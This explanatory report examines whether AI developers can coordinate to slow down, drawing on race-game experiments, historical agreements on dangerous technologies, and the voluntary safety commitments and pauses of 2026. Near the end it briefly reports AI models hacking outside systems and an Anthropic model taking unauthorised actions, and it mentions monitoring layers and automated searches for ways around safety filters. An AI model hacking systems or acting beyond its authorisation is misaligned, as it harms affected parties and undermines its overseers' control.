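The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that being further behind slightly lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

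The game's rules may also explain part of the effect. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose can choose Unsafe for the higher immediate payment and risk nothing. A company that is behind in the real race doesn't have this protection, because a catastrophe would harm it too.

These patterns came from exploratory analysis, so they need to be tested on new participants before anyone relies on them. In the game, one player's unsafe choices could make the other lose the prize but couldn't cause a disaster for both. The players also couldn't make promises to each other. The experiment therefore shows how people may react to a rival in a race, but it doesn't test whether a shared goal would restrain them. Fernández Domingos and Han's recommendation to reduce competitive pressure is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every version of the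 game had the same amount of competition.

Such variations would be cheaper to test on language models than on people, but simulated companies are a doubtful guide to what human executives would do. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same game and compared them with the human results. Models that could repeat the rules correctly often lost track of the race or miscalculated what a choice was worth. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or relabeling the choices, could change how they played. Models that chose Unsafe equally often overall could respond quite differently to risk, their rivals and their position in the race. In races with three to five players, the effect of adding competitors varied by model.

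### From students to companies and states

Promises can have value without an outside enforcer. Ostrom's participants kept most of theirs even when they could gain by cheating. But groups cannot count on everyone to keep a promise made face to face. Laboratory games can show that a general claim about human behaviour is false, but the exact rates of promise-keeping are unlikely to carry over to companies or states.

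Even a low rate of cheating could be too high for AI. A fishery can survive if people break an agreement 13 percent of the time. If five companies each had an independent 13 percent chance of breaking a pause, there would be about a 50 percent chance (0.87⁵) that all five would keep it. At the 4 percent rate of the groups that chose their own fines, that chance would be about 82 percent.

The stakes in these games are also small. Fehr and Gächter's students earned an average of 34 dollars for about two hours. The companies racing to build AI stand to gain or lose billions, and a government may believe that its country's security is at risk. Ostrom's results with 10 and 25 tokens suggest that promises weaken as temptation grows, but not by how much when the stakes are this high. However, the students usually chose anonymously. Executives have reputations to protect and will have to deal with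 each other again, which could make them more likely to keep their promises.

Students also decide for themselves, and their emotions influence what they do. When Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people to imagine meeting someone who had contributed far less than the rest of the group, they typically rated their anger at 6 out of 7. Fehr and Gächter think this anger is why people pay to punish when they get nothing in return. An angry chief executive still has to justify the cost to investors, and may prefer to leave the punishment to someone else. Fines can also weaken goodwill.

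The experimenters had already solved the hardest practical problems. A computer accurately reported every contribution or total, and when one participant fined another, the experimenter took the money. The participants decided whom to punish, but they relied on an authority that nobody could defy. Rival states have no such authority above them, and companies have one only if a government provides it.

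Groups that did well under penalties often did badly at first. Fehr and Gächter's students went through several costly rounds before punishment raised their earnings, and most of Gürerk and colleagues' participants started out in the group without sanctions. Participants could learn from these mistakes because the games were repeated.

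## What made past agreements on dangerous technologies hold or fail?

The participants in these experiments could trust a computer to report what the others had done. Scientists and governments that agreed to hold back a dangerous technology usually had to find this out for themselves, and one government hid a huge breach for nearly two decades.

### Keeping fission secret

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb could be built. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs the plan from letters and telegrams. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay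 printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

Szilard nearly succeeded. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but then gave way to the majority of his colleagues. A rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, as did two prominent British physicists. That left Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published evidence that fission releases neutrons. In early April, Joliot replied that he favored publishing.

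The French were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was, but they thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, which as far as they knew was the idea of two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and their funding. An inaccurate American news release had also convinced them that the important results were already leaking out. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, Smyth instead traces the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review*. On either account, the French seem to have taken an American publication as a sign that the Americans weren't withholding results.

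Szilard wanted to keep withholding results even though the French had not joined. He argued that they would eventually have to, because the Americans would see Joliot's results while Joliot could not see theirs. That disadvantage would have penalized the French without anyone enforcing it, but Szilard's colleagues gave up and published. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which prompted scientists in Germany to alert their government.

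A year later Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, tried again through the journals. He asked editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which would hold back the sensitive ones and publish them later with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. According to APS News (2024), *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers in April 1946, including those on the discovery of plutonium.

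Secrecy may have affected the war. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor, and he reluctantly kept the figure to himself. German scientists got their own measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

By June 1940 Germany was defeating France, and people who had opposed secrecy a few months earlier now accepted it. The plan also depended on fewer people, because a handful of editors could now stop a paper, while in 1939 any laboratory could have undone the plan by publishing. But the physicists gave up only publication and continued the research. Their secrecy helped their own side win a race, and people agree to that much more easily than to slowing down.

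### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee wanted the pause to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them, and it proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

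Nobody inspected laboratories or threatened penalties to enforce the recombinant DNA pause. Some scientists resented the request, while others did more than it required. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop work he had already begun. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed", though no one can be sure of that without inspections. But biologists had little to gain from breaking the pause in secret, because they were rewarded for publishing their experiments, and publishing would have exposed them.

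In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. James Watson, a member of Berg's committee, now wanted to end the pause without the strict categories of experiment one working group had proposed. On the last evening, lawyers described the lawsuits and regulators the scientists might face. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to show they could finish what they had started. The next day they voted to resume most of the work under safeguards, with only four or five against.

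A day later, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the field, adopted the result as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. Laboratories that broke the rules now risked losing their funding. Martin Cline, a California physician, lost some of his federal grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without approval.

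The unenforced promise therefore had to last only seven months and cover a limited set of experiments, and a meeting was already planned to decide what came next. It also came before much money was at stake. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes an early tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes, but no company was yet selling a product made with the technique.

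### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, amid worldwide alarm about radioactive fallout. As Burr and Montford (2003) explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, the Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the others did, and all three governments then hurried through more tests before talks began on 31 October.

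The Soviet Union continued testing nuclear weapons into November 1958. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said that this released the United States from its offer, but that the country would hold back from testing "for the time being". The Soviet tests soon stopped. If Eisenhower had followed a grim trigger strategy, answering any breach by racing forever, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

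At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the American commitment to the nuclear testing moratorium expire. He considered the country free to test again, but promised to announce any tests in advance. Time magazine reported that the Soviet Union had said it would not test until another country did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held back for another year and a half.

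Meanwhile they argued about verification. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but underground tests could look like earthquakes. Experts from both sides proposed a network of 170 monitoring posts to detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. An official quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* said the estimates for underground tests rested largely on data from one explosion. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but a country that is behind may resist inspection even if it isn't cheating. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

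On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. In the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy said it had carried out more than 40 tests in two months after preparing in secret for many months. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April. Kennedy refused to offer another "uninspected moratorium". He said that a free society couldn't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place.

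Keeping an agreement can weaken a country's ability to retaliate if the other side breaks it, which is a serious problem for any agreement that relies on the threat of retaliation. The longer the United States kept its promise not to test nuclear weapons, the less able it was to respond quickly if the Soviet Union resumed testing. Soviet tests were easy to detect, but by the time they were detected, the Soviet Union already had its advantage.

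In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against nuclear testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least five or six a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, although France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It banned the tests that everyone could see, but these were not necessarily the ones that mattered most to the arms race, which continued as underground tests became routine.

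### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. Britain then drafted a treaty with on-site verification. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that American and Soviet negotiators worked out a final text without it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members agreed never to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons.

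At the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 facilities, some of them nominally civilian, and factories that could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

Soviet documents on the biological weapons program are still secret, so historians have to infer the reasons for it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points to perceived foreign threats and the way the Soviet military acquired weapons. He also thinks Soviet biologists, whose field was backward, offered the military new weapons to bring genetic engineering into the country. Scientists at Asilomar had used their professional influence to restrain the same technology.

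The Soviet leaders may have doubted that the Americans had stopped. Until mid-1971, American agencies fed them false reports of a continuing secret programme, apparently to mislead Soviet scientists. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, which says the reports may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. But in later testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the reports had not affected the decision to violate the convention. If he is right, better assurance that the Americans had stopped would not have been enough to prevent the violation. Inspections might still have helped by making such a large programme harder to hide.

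The Soviet Union suffered very little for the breach. In 1989 the director of one of its laboratories defected to Britain and revealed the programme. British and American leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet government as many as 15 times over the next two years, without success. Under American pressure, President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but talks about access to Russian military laboratories collapsed in 1996. The convention still has no verification system. A working group on verification and other subjects had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

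### Barrett's theory and the Montreal Protocol

The most successful of the five agreements dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. A country that stops using CFCs bears the cost itself, but the whole world benefits, so each might prefer to let others do it.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett worked out when a treaty can survive this temptation. He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his model, the members do what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself.

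Suppose there are 100 countries. Cutting pollution costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. No country will act alone, because it would lose 6. If all of them acted, each would gain 390.

Suppose each member of a treaty spends 10, and this gives every country, member or not, a benefit of 4. A treaty with three members is stable. Each gets 12 in benefits, so it gains 2. If one leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop and the country that left gets nothing. With four members, each gains 6, but a country that leaves gets 12 for free, because the remaining three still do better by continuing than by stopping. They could threaten to stop if anyone left, but carrying out the threat would hurt them too, so nobody has reason to believe it. The treaty stays at three members and achieves almost nothing.

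Trade restrictions can change this. Suppose each trading partner is worth 0.2 to a country, and members refuse to trade with non-members. A country that joins still pays a net 6 to cut its pollution and loses its trade with outsiders, but it gains trade with members. Once 65 other countries have joined, every remaining country is better off joining. A country that left a complete treaty would save 6 but lose trade worth 19.8. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the main difficulty is reaching the tipping point.

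The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked in much the same way. Its members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and later stopped importing products containing them. To help reach a tipping point, the protocol took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that the trade restrictions were believable because they also served the members' interests. Without the restrictions, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

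Poorer countries had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer and more pressing uses for their money. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to cover their added costs. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. Both had joined by 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

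Trade restrictions and payments helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, but cutting CFCs was also in the United States' own interest. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion. It put the benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at about $3.6 trillion under the protocol and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. On those figures, the country was not in a prisoner's dilemma, because cutting CFCs was the better choice whatever others did. Large chemical companies such as DuPont could also expect to sell the substitutes.

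Cheating was hard to hide for long, because CFCs collect in the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply.

### Comparing the cases

| Agreement | Parties and common interest | What others could check | Cost of a breach | Result |
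| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission papers, 1939 | A few laboratories that feared Hitler | Publications | None | One refusal ended the plan |
| Fission papers, 1940 | American physicists and editors close to war | Papers before publication | Editors would not print the paper | Held through the war |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists worried about accidents | Publications | Reputation, later funding | No known breach |
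| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Three governments under pressure over fallout | Most explosions, but not preparations | Rivals resume testing | Collapsed after almost three years |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | States that renounced the weapons | Almost nothing | Protests | Huge secret programme |
| CFCs, 1987 | States that wanted to protect the ozone layer | Trade and the atmosphere | Lost trade or aid | Every UN member joined |

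Agreements seem to hold better when others can detect violations, preferably before the violator has gained much. The two scientific agreements that held also involved small communities whose members cared about each other's opinion. Such ties weren't enough in 1939, even though Joliot's team belonged to the same community and shared the same fear. The Montreal Protocol shows that agreements can hold without close ties if the rules make joining worthwhile.

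Six outcomes are too few to show how much each of these features matters, especially since the features tend to occur together. The biologists had a small community, a short pause, visible results and little money at stake, so nobody can tell which of these kept them to their promise. These are also famous cases, and many other proposals may have failed too early to be remembered. A successful secret breach would also look like compliance. In 1988, a count of agreements with no proven breach might have included the Biological Weapons Convention, which was being breached in secret.

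AI companies would give up much more than the biologists who paused their research in 1974. Those biologists risked publishing a few months late, while an AI company that paused could lose customers and investors to a rival. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a company that agreed to build less capable AI would have no obvious substitute to sell.

AI is also easier to conceal. A powerful new model makes no explosion and leaves nothing in the atmosphere, and a company can use it internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists. Proposals for AI treaties often focus on large data centres because they are harder to hide. In this respect AI most resembles biological weapons, because the same laboratories, equipment and skills serve both permitted and forbidden work. It took a defector to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, and AI companies have thousands of employees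 who could reveal a breach.

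## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

AI companies have made many of their safety promises in public, so outsiders can check some of them without waiting for a defector.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on what the models could do, and protect the models' weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

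Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on each. They counted only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

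The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, then Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Members may take their promises more seriously, but the commitments also suited them better, because some of the other companies build few models of their own and have little to protect.

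Companies did best where a promise also served their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government, and no company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The 92 percent average for watermarking is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark.

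A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A company could guard its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scores therefore measure how much public evidence there is that companies kept their promises. A company also gets the same point for something it was already doing, so the scores can't show that a promise changed anything.

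### The Seoul frameworks and the AI Safety Index

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that is easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set out what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading developers. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had published frameworks, while DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral had not. Z.ai and Mistral had both signed at Seoul, so their frameworks were 16 months late by then.

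The institute's reviewers found that the published frameworks rarely give numerical thresholds, so it is hard to tell what evidence would require a company to act. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and xAI's framework doesn't name anyone with the authority to decide.

Seven experts graded the companies on the index's 37 indicators in six areas. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

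These grades are informed opinions more than measurements. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, and they had to assume that official company reports were true. Companies also score higher on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey. The difference between a C and a C+ probably means little, but the gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is large.

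The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. It set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required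 the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up with them.

The policy did affect Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop more accurate filters for this purpose. This is among the better evidence that a voluntary promise can change an AI company's conduct, although it comes from the company itself.

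Anthropic also made the promise easier to keep. The same month it activated the safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights, from the threats its security standard covered. It reasoned that the few employees capable of theft did not add much to the risks in question. That may be correct, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to approve the change.

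Some lapses were minor. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first year and admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and removed the promise to pause. The new version separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally". An Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

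Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company also gave three practical reasons when it announced the change:

- Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, while slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and took so long that stronger models were out before they ended.
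- Governments had done less than it had hoped, and American politics had turned against regulation.
- The safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build. A RAND report considered it "currently not possible" to secure weights against the most capable state attackers.

These are reasonable grounds to think the old promise would have been hard to keep. But the argument about less careful rivals assumes that Anthropic is more careful than they are. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation in which one company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards "has not yet arisen", and it gave up the promise before the promise required it to pause.

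### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with conditional promises about "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could do the work of all its research staff at a competitive cost or could greatly accelerate AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may end the delay once it believes it has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or is close to one can make the same case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

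If a careless rival is instead level with Anthropic, then Anthropic isn't in the lead and not every competitor has strong safeguards, so Anthropic has promised no delay. This is probably the situation where a race is most dangerous. It is also hard for every competitor to have strong safeguards. If each of four rivals had an independent 80 percent chance of having them, the chance that all four did would be only 41 percent.

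A promise to hold back only if a rival does too can still be useful. In the two-developer game, a developer that holds back alone gets −2, so its rival has reason to doubt an unconditional promise. A conditional promise is easier to believe, and two companies that both make one and can check on each other have the beginnings of a self-enforcing agreement. If they can't check, both can keep racing while they wait for evidence that the other is holding back, without breaking their promises.

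Other companies have loosened their promises too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers note that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. One company's weaker safeguards could therefore justify another's. A reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though the same report gives Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine.

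Critics also object to how Anthropic explained the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic argues that the earlier policy read as unconditional, and that if Anthropic meant to pause only when others did, it could have said so from the start. This objection is reasonable because employees, customers and rivals may have relied on the original promise, and they will have less reason to rely on Anthropic's next promise.

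Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. It also publishes dated safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal, by its own assessment, in October 2026, almost three months early.

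### Why don't the leaders simply agree?

If one company can't safely pause alone, several could pause together. In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and all run organisations that are racing to build it. If the four met and decided to pause, she asks, would they really fail to win over the other people they needed or to work out the details of verification?

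Grace expects readers to object that China's leader would also have to agree, but questions whether AI company leaders are unable to contact him. They are rich, powerful and persuasive, and Grace doesn't think they are trying as hard as they could.

Grace's question is a good challenge to anyone who thinks the race is inevitable, but it leaves out several difficulties. Altman and Musk had spent years fighting each other in court and elsewhere, and each leader might sincerely doubt that the others would stop. Investors and employees can resist a chief executive's decision, just as they resisted the OpenAI board's decision to fire Altman. Competition law might also forbid an agreement to slow down. These difficulties don't prove that the four would fail, and Grace is right that they had not visibly tried.

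In June Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development. The Future of Life Institute found these endorsements heavily conditional. A pause would require several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that outsiders could verify. Neither company offered to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

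*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, followed in July. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not promise to slow anything themselves. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented in the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

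### Nine hours in September

On 12 September the leaders did what Grace had suggested they could, at least in words. Berkowitz (2026) describes the sequence in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

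Four rivals said the same thing in public posts over nine hours, and each knew the others had said it. Like the butcher and the baker who heard the same loudspeaker, each may have become more confident that the others would cooperate. But the four had not agreed on how much to slow down, when to do it, or how anyone would know if one of them didn't.

The most definite offer in Amodei's essay was to give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access like an employee's, with desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this on its own. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also said OpenAI need not wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before working on safety.

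David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour them over smaller rivals. Berkowitz also suggests a political motive. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and companies that volunteered to slow down might avoid harsher rules, so executives had a reason to post what they did even if they didn't mean it.

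### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should set up:

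- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure problems get fixed

Companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord's four layers don't include slowing down, so a company could comply fully and keep racing.

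The accord created no new legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

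At first the accord had no dates. In early December the six companies agreed on some with the White House task force responsible for AI, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
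| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for these controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Dates make the accord much easier to check. In January, for example, anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, the companies write their own minimum standards, and they need only "aim" to hold the board meeting. A company could meet every deadline without learning whether its controls work. The pledges also remain voluntary, so a company that missed a date would mainly face embarrassment and an annoyed government, which could cause it problems in other ways.

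### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic had begun its own efforts to slow down before the accord. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Among leading developers, only OpenAI had disclosed such a pause earlier.

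By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei had promised in September. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two further steps the company had taken by then. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this experimental and sees it as a small first step toward the legal speed limit he wants. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend.

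Some reports described a delay in release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Amodei might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. A company that only postpones a release can keep using the model internally, even to build the next one, while a delay in pretraining postpones the model itself.

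Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February, but within ten months it had held back training twice when its policy did not require it to. OpenAI reportedly never gave its safety team the computing power it had promised. The wording of a safety policy is therefore an unreliable guide to what a company will do.

### What did each step cost, and would it have happened anyway?

A promise that costs nothing is easy to keep, and it reveals little about what a company will do when restraint is expensive. Here is how the main steps of 2026 compare as of early December:

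| Step | Words, promise or conduct | Who can confirm it | Cost to the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' statement | Words | Anyone | Almost none |
| September endorsements | Words | Anyone | Almost none |
| White House Accord | Promise, now with dates | Partly the public, from January | Auditors, staff and some control |
| Embedded evaluators | Conduct, at Anthropic | The evaluators | Staff time and a risk of leaks |
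| 14-day wait | Promise | The evaluators, if they have access | Two weeks' use of each new leading model |
| Training pause after the July incidents | Conduct | The company | Several weeks on some models |
| Pretraining delay | Conduct | The company, possibly its evaluators | At least six weeks |

The steps that anyone can confirm are mostly the ones that required the least sacrifice from the companies. Amodei is the source for the biggest sacrifice, a six-week delay for safety, and an outsider can't easily tell such a delay from a project that was running late.

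The accord might most affect the companies that previously had the least oversight. Before it, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that xAI lacked any oversight or audit body and that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. An independent audit would therefore be new for most of them. But an Illinois law, SB 315, also requires independent audits, so some companies may have needed an auditor anyway. The internal monitoring team is a smaller change for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which already employ many safety researchers.

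Altman decided not to take OpenAI public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, which suggests that the delay didn't leave it short of money, though it may look costlier than any of the examples above.

The 14-day wait is modest. If Anthropic trained a leading model every four months, the wait would rule out using each one for research for about 12 percent of the time until the next. Anthropic could keep using older models during the wait, and might spend some of it testing the new model anyway.

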